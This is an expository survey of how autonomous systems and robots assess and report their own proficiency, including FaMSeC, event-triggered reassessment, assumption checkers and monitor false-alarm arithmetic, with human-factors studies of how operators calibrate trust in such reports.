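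A system whose model fits the world can also give bad advice if its programmed objective doesn't match what people want. In *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich call the first kind of match model alignment and the second goal alignment. A robot can test its model by comparing how often its actions led to each result with the model's probabilities. If the two differ significantly, the robot should report that its model may be too inaccurate for the mission. If they match but the robot keeps failing at its task, the programmed objective is probably wrong.

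### Five factors of machine self-confidence

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework that judges a planning system by five factors. In the paper's running example, an automated truck delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Before each trip, a human supervisor uses the system's report to decide whether to send the truck.

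The truck plans with a Markov decision process. This kind of model lists the possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. An algorithm called a solver uses these to compute a policy, which specifies the action to take in each state.

| Factor | What it assesses | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
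| Alignment with user intent | Whether the programmed task is the one the user wants | Uncertainty about the supervisor's preferences |
| Model and data validity | Whether the model's predictions match observations | A coarser description of time and space |
| Solver quality | Whether the policy is good enough for the task | Too little computation during planning |
| Outcome assessment | Whether the policy is likely to produce acceptable results | A tighter deadline |
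| Past experience | How the system performed on similar tasks | Earlier failures on the same roads |

Israelsen and colleagues work out only solver quality and outcome assessment in detail. For solver quality, they compare a policy's rewards in simulation with those of a more thorough solver that they trust. Running the trusted solver on every new task would take too long, so they predict its rewards with a statistical model trained on earlier tasks.

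### Calculating outcome assessment

The system assesses outcomes by simulating the trip many times with its own model and policy and adding up the rewards in each run. The truck loses 100 points for each time step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and it gains 1,000 for reaching its destination. The evaluator sets a minimum acceptable total. If the minimum is 0, the truck must arrive within ten steps without being caught.

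The score is

I = (G − L) / (G + L)

G is the average amount by which the runs exceed the minimum, counting runs below it as zero. L is the average shortfall, counting runs above the minimum as zero. The score ranges from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the minimum.

Suppose the truck arrives after six steps in 60 percent of runs, for a total of 400 points, and the gang catches it after four steps in the rest, for a total of −1,400. Then G is 240, L is 560 and the score is −0.4. The truck usually succeeds, but the score is negative because a capture loses more points than a delivery gains. If the truck arrived in 90 percent of runs, the score would be 0.44.

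For a study with human operators, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) translated such scores into five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. On that scale, −0.4 is "bad" and 0.44 is "good".

A single score can hide differences that may matter to a supervisor. An even chance of gaining or losing 100 points gives a score of 0, but so does a 90 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 10 percent chance of losing 900. The score also doesn't identify the cause of a problem. In one simulation by Israelsen and colleagues, it fell to −1 on roads where the truck could normally do well, because the solver had not finished improving the policy. The forecast was correct for that policy, but a supervisor might conclude that the roads were too dangerous when the truck only needed more time to plan. Israelsen and colleagues therefore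 recommend reporting solver quality alongside outcome assessment.

### Why model validity is hard to compute

Model and data validity is the factor closest to the tests in earlier sections, but FaMSeC does not yet have a general way to calculate it. Israelsen and colleagues explain that it is easier to measure the quality of a finished plan than the quality of the choices behind it, such as which states to include in the model. If the model gives explicit probabilities, a system can compare them with records of past trips. Israelsen and colleagues list the surprise index and conflict measures among the possible tests. But the truck has no such records before its first trip on a new road network. When the probabilities are implicit in a simulator or a neural network, they consider how to design a suitable test an open problem.

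This gap affects the other scores because outcome assessment assumes the model is correct. Suppose 10,000 simulated trips give a success rate of 80 percent, with a random error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the real gang is faster than the simulated one, the true success rate might be 55 percent. Running a million more simulations would reduce the random error but not the error caused by the wrong speed.

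### Reassessing after a surprise

An assessment made before departure can become outdated during the trip, but repeating thousands of simulations at every step may be too slow. The Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA) algorithm by Conlon and colleagues repeats them only after a surprising observation:

1. Before the task, the system simulates it and stores the predicted probabilities of each monitored quantity at each time step.
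2. It calculates the outcome assessment from these simulations and reports it to the operator.
3. At each step, it compares every monitored quantity with the stored prediction and finds the lowest surprise index.
4. If the lowest index is at or below a threshold, the system runs new simulations from the observed state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new assessment. Otherwise it continues to the next step.

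The generalized assessment can rank results that have no natural score in points. Suppose rank 1 is a broken robot, rank 2 is a late delivery and rank 3 is an on-time delivery, and rank 2 is the minimum acceptable. Each acceptable result counts toward G as the number of ranks it is above the minimum, plus one, so a late delivery counts 1 and an on-time delivery counts 2. A broken robot counts 1 toward L. With probabilities of 30, 20 and 50 percent, G is 1.2 and L is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.6 by the same formula as before.

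Conlon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that delivered supplies to one of three destinations. The robot crossed a 50-by-50 grid with craters, which could break it, and dust, which made its movements less predictable. It monitored how many craters and dust zones were within 10 squares, so an unexpected number could trigger a reassessment before the robot reached them. After reassessing, it headed for the destination with the highest confidence.

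ET-GOA was compared with a single assessment at the start and with a random choice of destination, over 100 deliveries for each method. When the obstacles stayed in place, both kinds of assessment led to more deliveries than random choice and did not differ from each other. When the obstacles moved at the tenth step without the robot's knowledge, ET-GOA led to significantly more deliveries than either alternative.

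In another experiment, obstacles appeared at step 10 and disappeared at step 30, or the reverse. Confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. A surprise index alone could not have distinguished these changes, because an obstacle disappearing is as surprising as one appearing.

Separating the trigger from the assessment also makes false triggers less harmful. With two independent continuous quantities and a threshold of 0.05 for each, a correct model would trigger a reassessment in almost 10 percent of steps. That would be too many alarms, but a false trigger here mainly adds some computation, and the new assessment will usually be close to the old one.

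However, the experiments used a favorable kind of mismatch. The robot's model was a copy of the simulated world that lacked only the new obstacles, so its rules of motion were correct. ET-GOA starts the new simulations from the observed state but doesn't correct the rules if they are wrong. On the Royal Majesty, a satellite fix could have corrected the ship's position, but a projection that ignored the current would have immediately started to drift again. Designers could treat frequent reassessments as a sign that the rules are wrong, although the published algorithm doesn't include this step.

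### Tracking the model's assumptions

Assumption-alignment tracking checks whether the assumptions behind a system's algorithms hold and uses past experience to estimate how much a violation matters. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) tests it on a simulated robot that has to reach its charger within a time limit. The robot uses an overhead camera to draw a map, plans a path and steers along it.

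The researchers listed the assumptions behind each part and wrote a small program, called a checker, to test almost every assumption. Each checker returns true or false at every time step. Some test the inputs and surroundings, for example whether the camera image has little noise, whether the robot moves straight and whether the obstacles stay still. Others test results, for example whether the map stays consistent and whether the robot approaches the charger at the expected rate.

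A brief failure should count less than a lasting one, so the system smooths each checker's results:

new value = 0.3 × old value + 0.7 × latest result

True counts as 1 and false as 0. After a long series of true results, one false result lowers the value from 1 to 0.3, and a true result then raises it to 0.79.

The system first predicts the robot's arrival time with a formula that works when all the assumptions hold. The formula allows 4 seconds for each segment of the path, plus 1.2 times the path's length divided by the robot's top speed. The system then finds the 15 moments in past runs whose checker values were most similar to the present ones, and compares how long the robot took in each case with what the formula predicted. If the formula now gives 120 seconds and the limit is 150, the robot can take at most 1.25 times the predicted time. If 6 of the 15 past cases stayed within that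 factor, the estimated chance of success would be 40 percent with equal weighting, though the actual system gives closer matches more weight.

Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, varying the camera's noise and distortion and the wheels' speed and direction. The robot took longer when violations were more frequent, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They used two mazes as past experience and tested the predictions on the other two. Near the start, when the robot's progress so far was a poor guide, the checkers separated successful from failed runs reasonably well. Combining the checkers with progress worked best overall.

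The main objection to self-assessment is the amount of work it takes. The robot's decision-making software took 1,100 lines of code, while the self-assessment took more than 2,700. Israelsen and colleagues argue that a complex system has too many assumptions to list and check, and that designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. The maze results weaken this objection. One violation often caused others, so a checker could react to a problem it wasn't designed to detect, and the sensor checkers alone predicted success well for relatively little effort. A small set of checkers may therefore be enough, though the best set will probably differ between systems.

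*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to a real robot arranging blocks on a table and to tasks whose conditions changed partway through. The method relies on similar past cases, but it always selects the 15 nearest, even if none is close. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) therefore added a second assessment that estimates whether the first is correct. One of its four inputs is the average distance to the nearest past cases.

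### One score or several

Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a system could report all five FaMSeC factors or only the lowest, but they describe a combined score as largely notional. Cao, Gautam and their co-authors make the related criticism that nobody has a systematic method for identifying all the factors, assessing them accurately and combining them.

Averaging the factor scores would be a poor choice. If four factors score 0.9 and model validity scores −0.8, the average is 0.56, which looks good even though the other four scores may depend on a model that doesn't fit. Reporting the lowest score avoids this problem, but the operator also needs to know which factor it belongs to, because a poor model requires different action from an unfinished plan.

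Assumption tracking also produces one number, the chance of success, but derives it from past results instead of weights that a designer chose. The checker results remain available, so an operator could see a 40 percent chance of arriving on time together with the reason, such as a noisy camera. The operator can use the probability to decide whether to proceed and the failed assumption to work out what may need repair.

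### How often a warning is right

Whatever signal a system uses, someone has to decide how strong it must be before the system acts. Suppose the model is invalid in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The monitor detects 90 percent of these cases and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 checks there are 100 invalid cases, of which the monitor detects 90. It also gives 999 false alarms among the other 99,900 checks. The share of warnings that are right is

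90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8 percent

At one check a minute, this amounts to about 14 false alarms and slightly more than one correct warning a day. The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on how often the model fails. If the model were invalid in 1 of 100 checks, 48 percent of the same monitor's warnings would be correct. Designers often don't know the failure rate, so they may not know how likely a warning is to be correct.

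Even a warning that is usually wrong can justify withdrawing advice if relying on bad advice is harmful enough. For every 90 correct warnings there are 999 false ones, so withdrawing the advice after every warning prevents 90 cases of reliance on bad advice and loses 999 pieces of good advice. This is worthwhile only if relying on bad advice does more than 999/90, or about 11, times as much harm as losing good advice.

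A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. If it lowered the detection rate from 90 to 70 percent and the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent, 41 percent of warnings would be right, and there would be between one and two false alarms a day.

Waiting for a second warning can also help. If an invalid model stays invalid between checks and the two checks err independently, two warnings in a row are right 89 percent of the time. But the noise that caused the first false alarm may still be there a minute later. If half of all false alarms repeat, two warnings in a row are right only 14 percent of the time. A second check therefore helps more if it uses different evidence, though any second check delays the verdict.

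### Possible responses

Withdrawing advice is the most drastic response, and less drastic ones make sense when suspicion is lower. Suppose relying on bad advice causes a loss of 20 units, withdrawing good advice a loss of 5, and checking another instrument a loss of 1. If a warning has an 8 percent chance of being right, continuing to rely on the advice has an expected loss of 1.6 units, and withdrawing it has an expected loss of 4.6. Checking the other instrument is the best choice if it would settle the matter, because the loss is then only 1 unit.

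A system that only warns keeps displaying its advice and leaves the decision to the operator. This suits cases where the operator has another way to judge the situation. A useful warning identifies the assumption in doubt and the advice that depends on it. A navigator can act more easily on "GPS and Loran-C differ by 2 miles" than on "Position may be wrong" because the first warning suggests checking the receivers.

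Widening the stated uncertainty is appropriate if the model is still right on average but its errors have grown, for example because a sensor has become noisier. It helps less when a relationship in the model is wrong. For example, if a ship's projected position should be 8 miles farther west, a larger circle around the old position would still be centered on the wrong place.

Switching to another model requires a suitable alternative and a rule for choosing it. *The dynamics of belief* (Beggs and Tucker, 2022) describes a theoretical framework in which a system consists of modes, each with its own objectives, data and algorithms. The current mode calculates how well it and the alternatives suit the situation. When the current mode approaches its limits, the system selects candidates to replace it, and a threshold triggers the change.

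A system with a single threshold could switch back and forth between modes whenever the suitability score hovers near it. A designer can prevent this by using two thresholds, for example leaving a mode when its score falls below 0.4 and returning only when it exceeds 0.6. The operator also needs to know when the mode changes. On the Royal Majesty, the officers did not notice that the receiver had switched to dead reckoning.

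Withdrawing advice can itself cause harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, a system that goes blank during an emergency leaves the operator to take over at the worst moment. Designers can reduce this danger by withdrawing only the advice that depends on the failed assumption and continuing to display measurements that are still reliable.

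### How monitors fail

A monitor can miss a failure because it doesn't check the assumption that failed. Gautam and colleagues wrote no checker for the camera's position and orientation because writing one was too difficult. If the camera tilted, the other checkers might react to an inconsistent map, but they are not guaranteed to.

A more general weakness is that a monitor often uses the same data as the model it checks. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this about FaMSeC, whose scores come largely from the system's own model of the task. They mention two safeguards but consider the protection limited: low confidence in the model casts doubt on the scores that depend on it, and the minimum acceptable result is set outside the system. An outside standard can require the truck to arrive within ten steps, but the truck's model still predicts whether it will.

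A monitor that shares data with the model it checks can miss more failures in service than its test results suggest. Suppose a monitor detects 90 percent of failures in tests that disturb only the model. In service, half of all failures come from a faulty sensor that also supplies the monitor. If the monitor detects only 5 percent of these and 90 percent of the rest, it detects 47.5 percent overall. Adding more monitors that use the same sensor would hardly help. A separate sensor may not be enough either, because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns, backup components may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply.

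A monitor may also react too late, or the operator may lack the information, time or authority to respond. A monitor that has stopped working can look the same as one that has found no problem. To tell them apart, the system can display when the last check finished, and engineers can periodically feed the monitor a known fault to confirm that the warning reaches the screen.

Outcomes can test the self-assessment. Suppose the truck always predicts an 80 percent chance of success but succeeds in only 55 percent of trips. Its Brier score is then 0.31, while always predicting 55 percent would have given a better score of 0.25. The test doesn't measure whether a 55 percent success rate is good enough, because a truck that always fails can get a perfect score by predicting failure. It also requires completed trips, so it can't reveal an error before the first one.

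### European requirements

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems it classifies as high-risk to design them so that human overseers can understand a system's limitations, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, override its output and stop it. Providers must also collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular test of a situation model or set a maximum rate of false alarms.

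These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. *The National Law Review* gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. They apply from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover.

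The EU must take most of the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but they don't apply directly to certified aircraft equipment. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in March 2024, is more specific but non-binding. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. Under it, developers should monitor outputs, check whether inputs stay within the ranges and distributions for which they have established the system's performance, and inform users of deviations. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and invited comments until February 2026.

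## How operators use a system's report on its own reliability

EASA's guidance calls for warnings, but whether they make flying safer depends on what pilots do with them. Two simulator experiments on icing tested how pilots use an automated aid that is sometimes wrong.

Ice on a wing or tail disturbs the airflow and can cause a stall, in which the surface suddenly loses lift. A wing stall and a tail stall require nearly opposite control movements, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse.

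In the first experiment, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing encounters. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The status display probably did less harm because pilots using it still had to choose an action, and might notice at that point that the description didn't fit the aircraft's behavior.

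### Counting right and wrong advice separately

An average over all the approaches would have mixed the benefit of accurate advice with the harm from inaccurate advice. Researchers therefore need to count separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose an aid gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right:

| Operator | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Overall agreement | Correct decisions |
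|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Trusting | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92% | 80 |
| Selective | 72 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 77% | 87 |
| Distrustful | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42% | 58 |

The selective operator agrees with the aid less often than the trusting one but makes seven more correct decisions. Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two counts in a measure of sensitivity:

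d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. The selective operator's d′ is about 2.0, the distrustful operator's 1.3 and the trusting operator's 0.8. The distrustful operator tells good advice from bad better than the trusting one, but makes 22 fewer correct decisions because they reject so much good advice. Researchers therefore have to report the quality of the final decisions as well as d′.

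It also needs a group that works without the aid. If people get 90 cases right by themselves, none of the four operators in the table benefits from the aid. When there are more than two options, rejecting wrong advice doesn't guarantee a right decision, since a doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis may choose another.

A reliability display also takes time to read. Researchers can measure how long each decision takes, ask people to rate their workload, or give them a second task and see whether they neglect it. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) has separate measures for the robot's self-assessment, its communication of the result, and the person's understanding of it. Separate measures help researchers explain a disappointing result, because a robot can estimate its chances correctly but report them in a phrase that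 people misread.

Lee and See advised aiming for appropriate trust, so higher trust alone is not a measure of success. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, cites evidence that trust can lag well behind a change in a system's reliability, and that answers to trust questionnaires may change differently from behavior. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation on displays for fighter pilots, Taylor (2022) points out that a good display must sometimes show users that they should trust the system less.

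### Overall reliability or confidence in each case

McGuirl and Sarter's second icing experiment, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), tested whether pilots use an aid better when they can see its current confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other 15 saw its confidence on a display that, according to Taylor, showed the current level and how it had changed over time.

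The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals show that these pilots, somewhat like NAMAC's discrepancy checker, watched how the aircraft responded and changed what they were doing when the response was wrong.

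The results are strong evidence for such displays because they include stalls as well as opinions about the aid. But both groups had the aid, so the comparison does not show how either group would have performed without it. It also cannot separate the effect of the current confidence level from the effect of the trend.

Deters, Dimock and Selig (2006) describe a smart icing system in which a neural network senses ice and determines its effects on the aircraft. A network's confidence in its answer does not show whether its training covered the current conditions. McGuirl and Sarter studied how pilots used an aid's confidence information, not whether the aid could recognize that its model was wrong.

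Confidence reported for each case is more useful than an overall reliability figure when it changes whether the operator follows the aid. Suppose an aid is right in 90 percent of easy cases and 70 percent of hard ones, and half the cases are easy. A pilot who is right 80 percent of the time in both gains nothing from knowing that the aid is also right 80 percent of the time overall. With case-by-case information, the pilot can follow the aid in easy cases and ignore it in hard ones, and so be right 85 percent of the time. If the aid were right in 95 percent of easy cases and 85 percent of hard ones, the pilot would do best to follow it every time, and the case-by-case information would not change any decision.

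### Robots that report their chances

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid. Craters ended the task, and debris pushed the robot off course when it was driving itself. The map showed only the area near the robot and the parts it had already explored. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time or abort the task.

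Each participant did one group of tasks with reports from the robot and another without. A report consisted of one of the five phrases for FaMSeC's outcome assessment, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. For some participants, the program based the phrase on 100 simulations of that course, and for the others it chose the phrase at random. The researchers also gave some participants a robot that followed a good policy and others one that moved at random half the time.

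Participants had significantly fewer failures with a calculated report than with no report. The researchers call the effect moderate and report a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their other figures imply about 0.15. Participants also aborted more tasks with a report. Aborting avoids a crater but gives up the goal, so part of the drop in failures may come from abandoned tasks rather than successful ones.

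To measure reliance, the researchers compared the number of moves by the robot with the number by the participant:

control proportion = (robot moves − participant moves) / (robot moves + participant moves)

If the robot makes 20 moves and the participant 10, the result is 0.33. Participants drove significantly more by hand after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after the three better ones. The researchers found no differences among the three better phrases or between the two worst, so participants may have treated the five phrases roughly as two. Participants also tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate.

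The robot still did some of the driving after poor reports, and the researchers suggest looking for a bias toward automation. But some of the reliance that looks excessive may have been sensible under the bonus scheme. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each move by hand. Someone who drove 30 squares by hand therefore lost 3 points, the same as for aborting. Letting the robot drive the whole way lost fewer points on average than either choice if its chance of failure was below 60 percent.

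Trust rose strongly when the robot drove well, but the calculated reports did not raise it significantly, even though the analysis appears to have made differences in trust look more certain than they were. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire once after each group of four tasks, which would give about 310 sets of answers, but the statistics imply more than a thousand. The reports did significantly reduce failures, and measuring trust alone would have missed this main benefit.

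*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) also reports better performance, more informed choices between manual and automatic control, and increased trust. This is not independent confirmation, because the project's own summary, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under the same grid-world game.

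### Percentages beside radar images

A percentage can distinguish more levels of confidence than a phrase, but people don't necessarily use it well. Spain and Bliss tested this in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, using a task similar to combat identification. Forty-one students viewed simulated radar images for one second each, then decided whether each had contained a hidden enemy target.

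Before each decision, an aid stated its confidence that a target was present as 75, 50 or 25 percent, with a colored bar of matching length. The percentages matched how often targets were present in those images. In other trials the students had no aid. After every answer, the students learned whether it was right.

The students reported more targets when the aid was more confident, and Spain and Bliss conclude that they had calibrated their compliance to the system's confidence. But the students also gave more false alarms. With clear images, they reported a target in 63 percent of target-free images when the aid stated 75 percent confidence, compared with 26 percent when it stated 25 percent. Spain and Bliss see this as a form of automation bias, in which people use an automated cue instead of processing the information themselves.

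A higher false-alarm rate does not prove this, however, because people should report a target more readily when one is more likely to be there. The number of correct answers is a better test. Spain and Bliss don't give it in the paper, but their averages imply the following:

| Images | Stated confidence | Students reported a target | Correct answers | Correct if they had simply followed the percentage |
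|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75% | 77% | 70% | 75% |
| Clear | 25% | 34% | 70% | 75% |
| Poor | 75% | 80% | 64% | 75% |
| Poor | 25% | 40% | 53% | 75% |

The last column shows how well a person would do by ignoring the image, always reporting a target when the aid gives 75 percent and never reporting one when it gives 25 percent. The students did worse in all four conditions. With poor images, where their own judgment was little better than guessing, they reported targets at about the rate the aid gave, or somewhat more often. Psychologists call this probability matching. If targets are present in 75 percent of cases, someone who guesses "target" at random in 75 percent of them will be right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 percent of the time, while someone who always guesses "target" will be right 75 percent of the time.

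The students relied on the aid more when it was more confident, so their reliance looked well calibrated, but they did not make the best use of the information. A display could address this by comparing the aid's accuracy with the operator's own, so that the operator knows whose judgment to prefer in each case.

Spain and Bliss also varied the aid's reputation. They told some students it was an advanced system with superior test scores and others that it was obsolete, although its advice was equally accurate. With clear images, the description made no significant difference. With poor images and a stated confidence of 50 percent, students reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images with the "expert" aid and 12.8 with the "novice" one. A confidence of 50 percent gives no reason to prefer either answer, so the description changed how much students relied on the aid without giving them better information.

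Delaying the advice is one way to make people use their own judgment. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment on computer-aided detection in which people missed fewer targets when they searched the display themselves before seeing the computer's result. The delay would be harder to justify during an approach in icing conditions, where a pilot may have only seconds to respond.

### Warnings that appear only when needed

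People may stop paying attention to a continuous display or fail to connect it with their next decision. Okamura and Yamada therefore tested prompts that appear only when someone seems to rely on a system too much (*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, 2020).

They define over-trust by comparing three probabilities. P_auto is the probability that the system does the task correctly, P_man is the probability that the person does, and P_trust is the person's estimate of P_auto. Over-trust occurs when

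P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

Here P̂_man is the person's estimate of P_man. In over-trust, the person believes the system is better at the task when the person is actually better. Under-trust is the same with both inequalities reversed. The program can't observe the person's belief, so it infers the first inequality from their choice to use the system. It still needs information about whether the person or the system is actually better.

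In the experiment, participants flew a simulated drone along a road and inspected checkpoints for potholes. At each checkpoint they chose between automatic inspection and looking at the image themselves. An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. After six checkpoints in good weather, a thunderstorm began and the reliability of automatic inspection fell from 90 to 50 percent.

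If a participant repeatedly chose automatic inspection during the storm, the program showed a prompt just after the choice. The prompt therefore came too late for that decision but could influence the next one. Four groups each received a different kind of prompt, and a fifth saw only the indicator:

| Prompt | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | d′ for potholes, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
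|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea," was the only prompt that referred to the participant's choice. Only the group that received it differed significantly from the group without prompts in manual inspections and d′. The differences in correct inspections were not statistically significant. During the storm, participants got 85 to 90 percent of their manual inspections right, so they would have done better to inspect every checkpoint themselves. Even with the written message, they left more than a third of the checkpoints to the drone.

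Manual inspection also took longer. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15 seconds and the flight to the next checkpoint another 10, so inspecting all 22 required checkpoints by hand would take 550 seconds. The limit was 510. It was therefore reasonable to rely on the drone for some checkpoints, although there was enough time to inspect 14 by hand. Okamura and Yamada suggest accounting for such reasons in the definition of over-trust by multiplying P_man by a factor that reflects how willing the person is to do the task manually.

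The sample is another weakness. The analysis includes only 116 of the 194 participants, those who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. This left 18 to 29 people in each group, and those excluded from one group may have differed from those excluded from another. In a later drone experiment with 70 participants, a simple prompt helped both people who relied too little on the system and people who relied too much.

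McGuirl and Sarter's finding that a continuous display helped doesn't necessarily contradict this study, because the two experiments made different comparisons. McGuirl and Sarter compared continuous confidence with a single overall figure, while Okamura and Yamada gave every group a continuous indicator and tested what prompts added to it. Neither experiment compared a continuous display alone with event warnings alone. McGuirl and Sarter also tested instructor pilots, who flew 28 approaches, while Okamura and Yamada tested members of the public, who had less than nine minutes to learn what the indicator meant. Both results are compatible with a design that keeps the confidence visible and adds a warning when the operator's behavior doesn't match it.

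Pilots' comments on Taylor's display support a similar combination. His prototype for automated dogfights showed whether the aircraft was in an offensive, neutral or defensive position, and gave a percentage chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the three-way indicator useful, but some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. Taylor also found that the software revised its assessments several times a second, so the display had to change more slowly for a person to follow it. These are early comments rather than measurements of pilots' decisions, so they don't show whether a category or a percentage leads to better decisions.

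A later design predicts how likely the operator is to hand the current task to the system with and without a cue, and shows the cue only when it would improve the operator's reliance enough. This could reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it requires a model of the operator as well as one of the situation, and the operator model can also be wrong.

### Phrases, numbers and named faults

None of these experiments compared how well people used the same information when it was given as a phrase and as a number. A designer who chooses phrases also has to decide which scores each phrase covers. A score four-fifths of the way up the scale was labeled "good" confidence in the grid-world study, but "very good" in a later demonstration by the same group. An operator who moved from the first system to the second could rely on the second more, even if it performed no better.

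There is even less evidence on whether operators would do better with a score or with the name of the failed assumption. The assumption checkers that Cao and colleagues used could supply that name. In a separate online study, people preferred a robot that could recognize and communicate its failures over one that could not, but this does not show that they would make better decisions with it.

The first icing experiment indirectly supports telling operators which assumption has failed. Pilots coped better with inaccurate information when the display described the situation than when it told them what to do. A message that names the failed assumption also describes a condition, which the operator can check. But if the checker has identified the wrong fault, the operator may trust the message too much because it is specific.

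A direct test would give all participants the same monitor and the same faults. One group would see a score, another the name of the failed assumption, and a third both. Some of the messages should be wrong, and the researchers should measure both whether participants stop relying on the advice and whether they can repair the problem.

### Who has tested the detection of a wrong model

Four groups of researchers measured how people used information about a system's reliability. Their tasks were the icing approaches, the grid world, the radar images and the drone inspections. None of the groups tested whether people make better decisions when a monitor detects that the situation model is wrong.

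In two of the four experiments, the radar and drone tasks, the researchers set the reliability values. In the grid world, the program calculated its report before each task by simulating the course, and never compared a prediction with an observation. According to the paper, these simulations used the robot's good policy. If so, the reports were too optimistic for robots that moved at random half the time, because the program's model didn't match how those robots behaved. The program had no way to detect this mismatch, and the main analysis of the reports combines those robots with the ones that drove well. The fourth experiment, by McGuirl and Sarter, tested how pilots used the confidence display.

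*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) comes closest to connecting detection with a human decision, in a demonstration of the ET-GOA algorithm on a real wheeled robot. In tests without a supervisor, the robot's surprise index fell significantly when its movements were noisier than its model assumed or when something unexpectedly blocked its path. For the demonstration, the researchers put a cardboard box in front of the robot, which had to reach its goal within 100 seconds. The robot stopped, its position no longer matched the prediction, and the algorithm ran new simulations that included the box. The report changed to "very bad confidence". The supervisor then steered the robot around the box by remote control and let it continue when its reported confidence returned to "very good".

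The researchers ran this demonstration ten times, but the supervisor was the paper's first author, who already knew how the system worked. They did not include a comparison with a supervisor who saw only the video and the robot's position. The demonstration shows that the components work together, but the paper says full studies with human participants are still needed.

*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a later study of this kind, in which 21 people worked with a real robot that predicted its abilities before a mission and updated the prediction along the way. The researchers wanted to know whether the predictions helped people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks, but the project page doesn't yet give results. Another group is preparing to test a maritime threat assessment aid that estimates its own reliability. So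 far, 35 people have completed three simulated surveillance scenarios to provide a baseline.

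## What happens when the self-assessment is wrong

In the demonstration with the cardboard box, the warning was right. A monitor can also warn about a model that fits the situation, or stay silent about one that doesn't. That gives four cases:

| | Warning | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Model fits | False alarm: the operator rejects good advice or spends time checking it | The operator follows good advice |
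| Model doesn't fit | The operator sets bad advice aside, if they believe the warning | Miss: the operator follows bad advice unless something else raises doubt |

The operator sees only whether the system gives a warning. Without other evidence, they can't tell a correct warning from a false alarm, or a missed problem from a situation where the model still holds. False alarms don't harm an operator who has learned to ignore warnings, but correct warnings don't help them either.

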